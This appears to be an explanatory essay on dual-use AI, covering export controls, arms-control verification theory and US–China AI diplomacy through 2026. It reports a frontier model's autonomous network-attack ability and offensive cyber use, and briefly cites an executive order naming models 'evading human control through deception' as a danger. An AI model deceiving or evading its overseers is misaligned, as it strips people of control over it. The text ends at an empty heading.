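# Dual-Use AI and How Its Strategic Weight May Change

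## What dual use means for an AI system

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Uranium enrichment produces fuel for power stations and material for bombs, and satellite navigation guides delivery vans and missiles. Governments have controlled trade in such goods for decades, mainly by listing physical items and related software. Artificial intelligence (AI), the building of computer systems for tasks that normally require human intelligence, is also dual-use, but it fits the category less neatly because the most capable models are general. One model can draft a contract, plan a supply route and search a network for weaknesses, and its developer may not know which of these a customer intends.

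A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, was one of them, and Anthropic let only a handful of organisations use it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, ran it on the browser's code to find vulnerabilities, which are errors that let an attacker make a program do what its developers never intended. Firefox 150, released that month, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had identified, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Mozilla statement that an earlier Anthropic model had led to 22 such fixes in Firefox 148.

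The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* cites a Financial Times report that the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence service, uses Mythos for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic reportedly placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model. This account rests on press reporting, but there is firmer evidence that Mythos can do such work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, confirmed that the model can carry out multi-stage network attacks autonomously, as The Next Web also reported.

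An AI model searches for software flaws in the same way for Mozilla as for an intelligence agency. It reads code, looks for places where the program might mishandle an input, and tests them. Once it finds a flaw, Mozilla writes a patch, while the agency can keep the flaw secret and build an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Writing an exploit takes further skill, but defenders do it too, to prove that a bug is real. US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's network operations, has one AI officer for both offensive and defensive work, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

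The date also matters. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), just a few months before the Firefox work, maintainers of open-source software knew AI-written security reports mostly as unwanted slop. The reports looked plausible but were often wrong, and checking them took far more effort than producing them. A model that bad at finding flaws has little dual use in hacking, even if it is labeled dual-use.

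### Two senses of the term

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gives both common meanings of "dual use". In the civil–military sense, people can use AI for civilian and military purposes. In the benefit–harm sense, which the paper introduces with "more broadly", people can use AI for beneficial and harmful ends. Civilian and military uses can each be beneficial or harmful, so the first sense is not a special case of the second, though "more broadly" suggests that it is.

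The civil–military sense of dual use sorts uses by who the user is, while the benefit–harm sense sorts them by what the user does to other people. A targeting system that an army builds solely to direct its artillery has no civilian market, so it is not dual use in the civil–military sense, and a commander can use it lawfully against enemy guns. A tool that clones a relative's voice over the telephone to extract money is harmful and has no military role. The underlying speech synthesis is dual use in the benefit–harm sense because it also gives a voice to people who have lost theirs. A rule that keeps a technology away from foreign armies may therefore do nothing about fraudsters at home.

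Brundage and colleagues give two arguments for calling AI dual use. The weaker one is that AI is dual use in the way human intelligence is, since some tasks that need intelligence are benign and others are not. This is true, but it is equally true of literacy. The stronger argument is that some particular tasks are themselves dual use. Software that examines programs for flaws can be used for both attack and defence, and a drone that delivers parcels need not differ much from one that delivers explosives. In such cases, a developer who sets out to automate only the benign task also automates most of the harmful one.

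### What the law has counted as dual use

The European Union's regulation 2021/821 is based on the civil–military sense of dual use. It covers items, including software and technology, usable "for both civil and military purposes". Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force* notes that this includes anything usable for designing, producing or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. According to the official summary, EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, whether an exporter needs permission depends on an annex of listed items, under headings such as electronics, computers and aerospace. AI has no heading of its own. An exporter of an unlisted dual-use item still needs authorisation if the item is for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for military goods that left the EU without permission. The regulation also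 applies the benefit–harm sense by covering cybersurveillance items likely to serve internal repression or serious human rights violations.

American export rules mix different senses of "dual use". *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as ones related to terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Those regulations also cover purely civilian items, and some purely military ones that do not warrant control under the separate arms-trade rules. An item can therefore fall under the "dual-use" export rules without being dual use.

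The United States wrote a definition specifically for AI in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. NTIA's *Glossary*, from a Commerce Department agency, sets out the order's term "dual-use foundation model". To qualify, a model had to:

- learn from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels);
- contain at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns;
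- apply across a wide range of contexts;
- perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: substantially helping non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. The definition did not mention military use. It did not mention beneficial uses either, presumably because the drafters took them for granted, so in practice it picked out dangerous abilities. It also covered models whose developers had added safeguards against the dangerous tasks, so it depended on what the model could do rather than what the product would allow.

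President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. His own order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2026), introduced a different category, the "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of cyber capability, and developers may voluntarily submit them for government review before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likens the new category to the sensors, lasers and avionics that states already treat as dual use. But the new category covers only hacking, while the rescinded order covered several related dangers, and outsiders cannot check where the threshold lies.

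### Which part of an AI system the label describes

People apply the label "dual use" to at least five layers of an AI system. The layers differ in what the supplier gives the user and in whether the supplier can take it back.

| Layer | What the user gets | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that supply compute, the processing power for training and running models | Only by recovering the hardware |
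| Training data and methods | Files, published papers, know-how | No |
| Model weights | The parameters a model has learned | No |
| Finished system | A model built into a product, with its software, sensors or vehicle | Seldom, unless the product relies on the maker's servers |
| Access as a service | Answers to prompts sent over the internet | Yes, by closing the account |

The same chip can train a weather model or a model that guides a missile. Methods are even less tied to a particular use, and they spread quickly. Brundage and colleagues observed in 2018 that other researchers reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks. Anyone who has a model's weights and architecture has the entire working model. A military purpose usually becomes visible only in the finished system, where an engineer connects a model to a weapon or a classified network.

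Access as a service is the layer that fits older law worst. A user who sends a prompt receives an answer but not the weights, and three Commerce Department advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, held that remote use of cloud software is not an export when no technology or source code changes hands. On 12 June 2026, however, the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

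The government's best argument is distillation, in which a rival puts many questions to a model and trains its own on the replies, so that access leaks some of what the weights contain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source. The comparison is legally fair but fits AI less well, because a distiller does not need to recover the original model, only to build one that performs nearly as well. The essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that individual answers might count as controlled technology when they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item. The label would then apply to the model's output instead of the model, covering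 instructions for making a nerve agent but not a cooking recipe. The department lifted its restrictions on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, but this left the legal question unresolved.

### Narrow and general, open and closed

A narrow model does one kind of task, such as finding tumours in scans or vehicles in aerial photographs, so an assessor can consider how that task could be used. A general model gets its task from the user's prompt, so an assessor has to test for abilities across many fields and may miss some. Generality alone does not make a model dangerous, and NTIA notes that not all foundation models display dual-use capabilities as the 2023 order defines them.

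How the developer releases a model matters as much as what the model can do. If people reach a model through its developer, the developer can refuse requests, keep logs, ban users or switch the model off. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for everyone because it could not block only foreign users at short notice. No company could switch off an open-weight model this way, because anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Users can also strip out superficial safeguards and give the model permissions that its developer never intended.

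The voluntary review that followed the June 2026 order reportedly leaves out open-weight models, even though one might expect rules on dual-use AI to be strictest for them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed at the White House, reported that the unpublished framework defines a covered frontier model as closed-source. The framework would then cover a closed model but not an open one with identical hacking skill.

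Dual use is also easy to confuse with the broader economic concept of a general-purpose technology, which is one that is used across most of the economy and needs many complementary changes to deliver its full benefits. With electricity, for example, factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The gains came when they rebuilt the factory around a separate motor for each machine. Uranium enrichment is dual use but not general-purpose, since hardly any industry needs it, while electricity is both. AI as a field is a strong candidate for both, though a single narrow model is not a general-purpose technology.

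### Three test cases

The Pentagon's chief technology officer has said that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, condenses large amounts of information into reports for analysts and helps with logistical planning, according to CPO Magazine. A chat assistant in that role is dual use in the civil–military sense, because a supermarket chain wants the same skills. It also meets the EU's definition, which is broad enough to include a lorry. Under the 2023 American definition, the assistant would have qualified only if the model behind it was also good at something like hacking or weapons design, whether or not it had military customers.

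A drone's image recogniser is nearly the opposite case. It is narrow and usually small, so the 2023 definition does not cover it, yet it has direct military value. A recogniser that picks out people from the air can serve a mountain rescue team or an infantry unit with the same weights. If an engineer retrains it on pictures of one army's tanks, it becomes a military tool with almost no civilian use. Its purpose is then fixed by the training data, rather than by the chip or the algorithm, though whether it does good or harm still depends on who uses it and against whom.

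A protein-design model proposes sequences of amino acids that should fold into a molecule with a chosen shape or function. Drug companies want such models for medicines, but people fear that someone could use one to design a toxin. Because states have banned biological weapons by treaty, an army's lawful interest in these models is largely medical, so the benefit–harm sense of dual use describes the problem better than the civilian–military sense. The EU definition covers the models through its clause on biological weapons. The 2023 order also named biological weapons as a danger, but its definition required broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters. A model trained only on proteins lacks the broad data and may have far fewer parameters. The order set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The 2026 definition of a covered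 frontier model leaves protein-design models out because it tests only for cyber capabilities.

All three systems are dual use in at least one sense, and so are tinned food, lorries and weather forecasts, but they differ in strategic weight. Strategic weight is how much having, lacking or leading in a capability changes what a state can achieve against its rivals. No government worries about a rival's lead in tinned food. An army that lost its chat assistant might go back to spreadsheets and more staff and work more slowly, but it might lose far more if it could not find the flaws in its own networks before an enemy did. Neither the dual-use label nor a model's place on an export list measures strategic weight. What gives an AI capability that weight, and how long does it last?

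## How hard it is to tell military AI from civilian AI

Rival states sometimes agree to limit a weapon that matters to both of them, as the naval powers did with battleships in 1922 and the superpowers did with long-range missiles in the 1970s. Each side then has to check that the other is complying, which is harder when the weapon closely resembles civilian technology. In 2023, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe proposed a theory of how much harder. They use "dual use" to mean having both civilian and military uses, and note that almost every technology fits this definition. Every modern arms control agreement has limited something with at least some civilian use, so being dual use cannot explain why states managed to limit warships but not anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference by two properties that vary between technologies, distinguishability and integration.

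### Catching cheats without giving away secrets

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

- **Physical properties.** A warship differs from a cargo ship in size, shape and material, but a lethal microbe is microscopic and may have peaceful uses too.
- **Development path.** Some military and civilian products come off the same equipment. Others need different designs and factories, so switching is expensive.
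- **Deployment pattern.** In the 1970s civilian rockets stood above ground at space centres, while missiles sat in silos on isolated ranges.
- **Speed of conversion.** The longer a state needs to turn a civilian product into a weapon, the better the chance that a rival notices.

A technology can score high on one attribute and low on another. The researchers then weigh the attributes and give the technology a single rating of high or low.

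Integration is how widely and deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It depends on pervasiveness (the range of tasks the technology performs) and marginal cost (the price of one more unit). Nuclear technology is important but niche because it is expensive and has only a few uses. Small drones are highly integrated because commercial competition made them cheap and both armies and industries found many uses for them.

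When military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI, cheating is hard to detect, so a government needs better spies or more intrusive inspections. Those inspections are dangerous to the host when the technology is highly integrated into its economy and military. Suppose two states banned armed drones and allowed unarmed ones. Inspectors would have to visit civilian drone factories to confirm that none was secretly making armed models. They could also learn how the country makes its other drones, which trade secrets are worth copying and which buildings to bomb in a war. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns much less about the rest of the host's forces. A workable treaty must therefore give inspectors enough access to detect cheating, but not so much that the host would prefer no treaty.

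### Four combinations and a case of each

| | Niche | Integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to a treaty (long-range missiles from 1970) | Inspections reveal too much, but states can manage with few (warships) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | States need intrusive inspections and can tolerate them (nuclear technology) | States need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them (anti-satellite weapons) |

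By the early 1970s, long-range rockets had only two uses, carrying warheads and putting payloads into orbit, and an intercontinental missile in its silo looked nothing like a space rocket on its pad. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the superpowers agreed on limits in the SALT talks.

Ships, by contrast, had many uses in war and trade, so a foreign inspector in a shipyard could have learned a great deal. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers but did not provide for inspections. Intelligence services could check compliance from outside, because large guns, heavy armour and advanced engines distinguished warships from merchant ships. Shipyards also tended to build each warship to its own design, while they mass-produced merchant ships.

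Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are much harder to tell apart, because nobody can know whether an enrichment plant is serving power stations or a bomb programme without going inside. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviets would use the inspectors to steal secrets from the nuclear industry, but not from other industries. They also thought inspections could make the Soviets less likely to attack, because Moscow could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

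Negotiators faced both problems with anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. By the 1980s armies depended on satellites for surveillance, navigation and targeting, and shipping companies and surveyors used them too. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections risked disclosing too much. Talks failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89.

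Bad relations between the superpowers do not seem to explain these failures. In June 1979 the two governments signed SALT II, on missiles, while their satellite talks were making no progress. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan came six months later. In 1987 they agreed on elaborate inspections for missiles but still could not agree on satellites.

### How far the evidence goes

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, a set meant to include every weapon and weapon platform that modern states have used to arm themselves. They rated each one from case studies, using a codebook to keep the ratings consistent. Some technologies changed rating over time, so there are 29 cases in total. Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart in 18 cases, of which 2 are niche and 16 are integrated. They are hard to tell apart in the other 11, of which 6 are niche and 5 are integrated.

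Those five are cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States reached an agreement only on biotechnology, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, had such serious verification problems that Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory. A critic could count it as evidence against the theory, since states did sign it. The convention fits the theory only if the theory is about verifiable agreements rather than agreements of any kind.

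Among the sixteen integrated but recognisable technologies, states often agreed to limits and protected their secrets by restricting or avoiding inspections. Under the Korean armistice, for example, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry. The overall pattern is clear, but five cases is a small sample, and the people who proposed the theory also rated the evidence. Some cases are also weak evidence about dual use, such as the lack of a treaty on hypersonic vehicles, which states had other reasons not to limit.

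The cases also show technologies moving from one combination to another. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme was then using the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks collapsed. By 1971, American analysts could easily tell space rockets from missiles, mainly because space missions had come to need larger, specialised boosters and the military had moved its missiles into silos. Better spy satellites mattered less.

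Military and civilian satellites became harder to tell apart over time. In the 1960s satellites were few and did narrow jobs, and American officials were confident that they could spot a bomb in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 contained no verification provisions. Space stations, a reusable shuttle and commercial satellite services came later. Engineers and customers brought about these changes without arms control in mind, and they could also make military AI easier or harder to tell from civilian AI.

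### The argument that AI is a worst case

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges". Their argument has five steps:

1. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose buried in the code.
2. Telling them apart will therefore require access to their inner workings, even if distinct military uses emerge later.
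3. AI is on course to spread widely through both armed forces and economies.
4. Anyone with that access could learn about many other weapons and products, so states will refuse it.
5. No limit on military AI can then be both checkable and acceptable, even after people understand better what AI is good for.

The case that military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI has grown stronger since 2023. Engineers can read ordinary source code, but a modern model consists mostly of learned parameters that even its developers only partly understand. Mozilla has used Claude Mythos Preview, and the NSA reportedly has too. An inspector could not tell from the model's weights which customer was using it, and showing the inspector the weights would give away the model.

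The third step looks sound too. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) lists military uses of AI, from intelligence analysis and targeting recommendations to back-office work.

The second and fourth steps are less secure because they assume that an inspector has to examine the software. An inspector might learn enough from the chips, the weapon or the system's behavior in a test. The forecast also goes beyond the study's evidence. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve or support weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, partly because states had little reason to limit them. Most AI is this kind of technology. States have not negotiated a treaty on the military use of electricity, but they have limited warships and missiles that run on it. The better model for AI may be a treaty on particular weapons that use it.

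### Where the difference is easier to see

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the theory to foundation models, which are large models that serve as a base for many tasks. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, uses "GPT" to mean general-purpose technology. The dilemma is that states want these models throughout their economies because they raise productivity, but the same models also strengthen armies. A rival that sees a country adopt AI cannot easily tell whether the country's purpose is economic or military.

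Where Vaynman and Volpe give a whole technology one rating, Hickey rates the parts of a model's life separately, in four overlapping stages.

| Stage | What a rival could examine | Distinguishability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very low | The broad principles are public, and a trained model fits in files that are easy to move unnoticed |
| Inputs | Data | Low | The bulk of the training data is general |
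| Inputs | Compute | Low to medium | Chips are physical, but they have uses from smartphones to finance |
| Capabilities | What the model can do | Falls as models improve | Long-term planning helps a company as well as a general staff |
| Use cases | Software | Medium | Armies can adapt a commercial logistics tool to military supply |
| Use cases | Hardware | High | Weapons are specialised and costly to repurpose |
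| Deployment | How civilians and armies use models | Varies | It rises with specialisation and falls when civilian advances carry over to armies |

Fine-tuning data is an exception to the low rating for data. Developers often fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. A set full of satellite images of missile launchers strongly suggests that the buyer has a military use in mind. But fine-tuning is cheap, so a state could show inspectors a civilian model and do the military training afterwards.

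Hickey's example of revealing hardware is Aegis, an American missile-defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but not longer-range ones. In 2009 Vladimir Putin approved of American plans to deploy it because it could do little against Russia's own missiles and was clearly aimed at Iran's. A more general model might also learn to predict the paths of long-range missiles, which would make that signal less reassuring. But the interceptors would still need rebuilding before they could hit such missiles, and a rival has a fair chance of noticing the work.

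The high rating for hardware does not apply to small drones, because many military models look the same as commercial ones. Vaynman and Volpe therefore put drones in the worst combination. Hickey argues that the software differs more, since a drone has to navigate with a small onboard computer while an office assistant can use a data centre. But this difference is of little help to an observer who sees only the aircraft.

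For deployment, Hickey proposes a conversion rate of *y/x*, where *x* is the percentage improvement in civilian capabilities and *y* is the resulting percentage improvement in military capabilities. If a new generation of models makes commercial programmers 20 per cent more productive but improves military planning by only 2 per cent, the rate is 0.1, and a rival has little to fear from the commercial success. At a rate near 1, civilian advances improve military capabilities by about the same percentage. Nobody has a common unit for measuring both kinds of capability, so the rate is more useful for thinking about the problem than as a statistic.

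Hickey judged in 2024 that civilian AI could be converted to military use only at a low rate, because models were too unreliable for most military work. The NSA's reported use of Mythos suggests that this judgement is out of date for hacking. The rate may remain low for much longer for guided missiles, because their makers must still build and test an airframe.

### Ways round the problem

Compute is the one input that outsiders can count. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips. When Hickey was writing, only the Dutch firm ASML could make the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced ones, and chip export controls already relied on this bottleneck. Large training centres also use a lot of power and give off heat that satellites and other sensors can detect. Hickey suggests combining satellite monitoring with facility inspections,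 much as nuclear inspectors trace uranium.

This is a good reply to the fourth step of the pessimistic argument, because an inspector can count chips without seeing what they compute. But the count does not show whether a bank or an army is using the chips. A treaty based on chip counts could limit only a country's total capacity, and both sides would lose some civilian uses as a result. Hickey calls regulating compute a coarse tool for this reason. The comparison with uranium also fails here, because nearly every industry needs chips. A chip count would also miss small models, including those that steer drones.

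To learn more, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. In principle, the owner of a data centre could keep a sealed record of each training run, and a computer that both sides trusted could repeat randomly chosen parts of the run and report only whether the results matched. The inspectors would learn whether the owner had told the truth about the training, and the owner would not have to disclose anything else. The scheme would require a complete inventory of chips, since a hidden data centre would defeat it, and hardware that neither side could tamper with. Even then, checking the training would not show the inspectors how an army later used the model.

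Hickey proposes testing models directly, under a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies". The original Open Skies Treaty let states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. In the digital version, states would run standard tests on one another's models and deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour, probably starting among allies. Testers would see the models' answers but not their weights. Hickey concedes that it would be hard to confirm which model a weapon contains. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, inspectors could check serial numbers and watch crews destroy the missiles, whereas an army can replace a tested model with a software update.

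This is one reason Hickey considers it more practical to limit weapon platforms than AI models. For example, states could cap the number of a certain type of missile or update older treaties to account for how AI improves those missiles. Hickey also sees promise in using AI for verification, since it can search more satellite and sensor data than human analysts have time for. But AI also makes fakes easier to produce, and Hickey leaves open which effect will be larger.

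Vaynman and Volpe propose restricting what states do rather than what they possess. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took this approach to chemical and biological weapons, banning their use in war, which armies can observe, but not their possession. But under such a rule, other states can respond only after the harm is done. Some uses of AI are also no easier to observe than the software itself. Everyone can see a drone swarm attacking a city, but the culprit behind a network intrusion may stay hidden for a long time, and nobody outside the command post can see whether an officer or a machine chose a target.

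### What governments had agreed by late 2026

Talks between the United States and China have focused on the two countries' conduct. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the countries' leaders agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Before Xi's visit to Washington that September, American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

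The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*, but both governments announced a dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. In the announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House wrote of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council wrote of AI. Differences in vocabulary had already caused trouble in unofficial talks that began in 2019, where American and Chinese experts found they needed parallel lists of definitions to follow each other, as Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains.

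Lonergan classes the September measures as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. She does not regard them as arms control, because they restrain neither side's AI and include no verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures largely avoid the problem of inspection, since each government chooses what to tell the other. They could still be valuable in a crisis if one side's software did something the other mistook for an attack.

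Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes a narrower promise that AI should not launch major strikes on its own, and adds that neither side has explained how this would work. The difference matters because Bessent's version could forbid an air-defence system from firing automatically at an incoming missile, while the narrower one would not.

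Neither version would be easy to check, because a strike that an officer approved looks the same from outside as one that a machine launched. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is also hard to check, but it is more credible because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war. The American think tank CNAS (2026) has proposed building on that shared interest by moving talks on AI in nuclear operations down to working-level experts.

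Wider negotiations have produced less. In November 2026, governments at UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to keep talking but left open whether any future rules would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had reported 98 states in favour of binding rules. This outcome fits Vaynman and Volpe's theory but does little to confirm it, because states that expect to gain from a weapon would oppose a ban even if it were easy to verify. At a separate summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, the United States and China both declined to join the declaration on responsible use, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline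 to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

Britain plans to try a different forum, the G20 group of major economies, when it takes over the presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact", and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

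None of the four mentions military use. That may make the compact easier to negotiate, since outside experts can test a commercial model without learning military secrets. But the compact would not cover any version that an army fine-tunes for itself. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China, which both stayed out of the declaration in A Coruña.

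## What makes a technology strategic, and why that changes

Governments that cannot agree to limit military AI still have to decide which parts of it to fund, protect or keep from rivals. Officials often debate which technologies are "strategic", but they use the word for three different properties. The first is usefulness, or how much a technology helps its users. The second is strategic weight, or how much it changes the relative position of rival states. The third is strategic level, or how much it needs attention from a state's top leaders because firms and armed services would handle it badly on their own.

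Well-trained fighter pilots give an air force a large edge, so pilot training has great strategic weight. Its strategic level is low, though, because the air force already has every reason to train pilots and a prime minister rarely needs to step in.

The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe proposed the idea of strategic level in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), which they revised in 2021. They express it as a product:

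*strategic level = importance × externality × rivalry between nations*

Importance is the asset's military and economic value. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on others, not on the firm or military service making a decision. It leads the decision-maker to invest too little, sell too freely or take too much risk from the nation's point of view. Rivalry is the extent to which that cost or benefit leaves one nation better off at another's expense.

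The factors are multiplied because an asset needs all three to be strategic. Suppose an official scores assets from 0 to 1 on each factor. A polio vaccine might get 0.9 for importance and 0.9 for externality, since vaccinated people also protect others and the manufacturer cannot charge for that. It might get only 0.05 for rivalry, because a country that wipes out polio makes its neighbours safer too. Adding the scores would give the vaccine 1.85 and rank it above a radar component that scored 0.5 on every factor, for a total of 1.5. Multiplying them gives 0.13 for the component and 0.04 for the vaccine, which leaders may have excellent reasons to fund other than beating a rival.

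### Engines, railways and nitrates

Ding and Dafoe describe three ways in which an externality can make an asset strategic. They call them the cumulative, infrastructure and dependency logics.

The cumulative logic applies where an early lead makes a later lead easier to keep, as with jet engines. A manufacturer needs very expensive test equipment, and its engineers learn much of what they know from engines that failed. When the firm decides whether to stay in the business, it considers its expected profits but not what the country loses if the engineers disperse and nobody can reassemble them in time for a war.

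A firm has little reason to weigh the military harm a sale may cause when much of that harm falls on others. In 1946 and 1947 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell Nene and Derwent jet engines to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers copied the Nene, and their version powered the MiG-15 fighters that fought American aircraft over Korea. Later engines were harder to copy because they depended increasingly on alloys and manufacturing methods that a buyer cannot work out from the finished part. China could build the airframe of its J-20 stealth fighter years before it could build a satisfactory engine, so the first J-20s flew with Russian engines.

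The infrastructure logic applies where one technology improves many others across an economy or a military, as railways and electricity did. Nineteenth-century railway companies chose their routes mainly for freight and passengers, and had little reason to value a line that would let an army assemble a week sooner. But in 1866 Prussia sent its troops towards the Austrian frontier along five railway lines, while Austria had only one.

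Radar is a military example. In 1940, Britain's coastal radar stations sent readings by telephone through control rooms to fighter squadrons, which could then wait on the ground until an attack was coming. Related research soon helped bombers navigate and warships find submarines. An air-defence command that funded radar research only to meet its own needs would have funded too little for the armed forces as a whole.

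The dependency logic applies where an outsider could cut off something a country cannot quickly replace. Before 1914, German farmers and manufacturers bought nitrate from Chile for fertiliser and explosives, and none of them had to pay for the risk of a naval blockade. The Royal Navy stopped the shipments within months of the war starting.

German industry had a substitute almost ready, as the chemical company BASF had recently begun making synthetic ammonia for fertiliser at Oppau. By late 1914 ammunition was short, and the government gave ammonia the highest priority, as BASF's *1914* recounts. The plant turned ammonia into nitric acid for the explosives industry. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Nitrate* (2014), Fritz Haber's process for making ammonia and Wilhelm Ostwald's for converting it together freed the German arms industry from its dependence on Chile.

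Broadberry and Harrison (2025), in *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, find that the decline of Germany's own agriculture contributed more to its wartime food shortage than any other factor. The army had taken too many men and horses from the farms, and war industries had taken machinery and nitrates.

### Why an essential good may not be a weak point

A good can be essential to a country without making the country vulnerable, as the economist Mancur Olson showed in the 1960s. In 1943, Allied bombers destroyed half of Germany's ball-bearing industry at Schweinfurt. Some vital military equipment could not work without ball bearings, yet the raids had no visible effect on war production. Germany had large stocks, and many bearings had been going into inessential uses. Managers kept the remaining supply for the uses that mattered.

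Olson argues that although some uses of a good may be essential, a country that loses part of its supply gives up the uses it needs least first. VoxEU's *Economic warfare and Mançur Olson* distinguishes tactical success, such as wrecking a factory, from strategic success, which is weakening the enemy. An attacker can wreck the factory and still fail to weaken the enemy if the enemy finds substitutes.

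But substitution does not eliminate the damage. Broadberry and Harrison describe a process in at least two stages. At first a country runs down stocks, finds other suppliers and cuts trivial uses, so its armed forces notice little. If the pressure continues, the easy options run out and each further saving does more harm, usually to civilians. An attacker who expects a quick collapse will not see one, and may wrongly conclude that the attack did nothing.

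Suppliers can overestimate their power. The Confederacy held back its cotton early in the American Civil War, expecting the shortage to force Britain to help it, but Britain did not. The Axis powers made a different mistake in the 1930s, when they tried to become self-sufficient in preparation for war. They replaced the imports that were easiest to replace, so the goods they still imported were mainly ones they could not produce at home at any price, such as oil. They imported less in total, but each lost shipload now did more harm. Similarly, a country that starts making its own ordinary chips could still depend on imports for the advanced ones it cannot make.

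### Two hard cases

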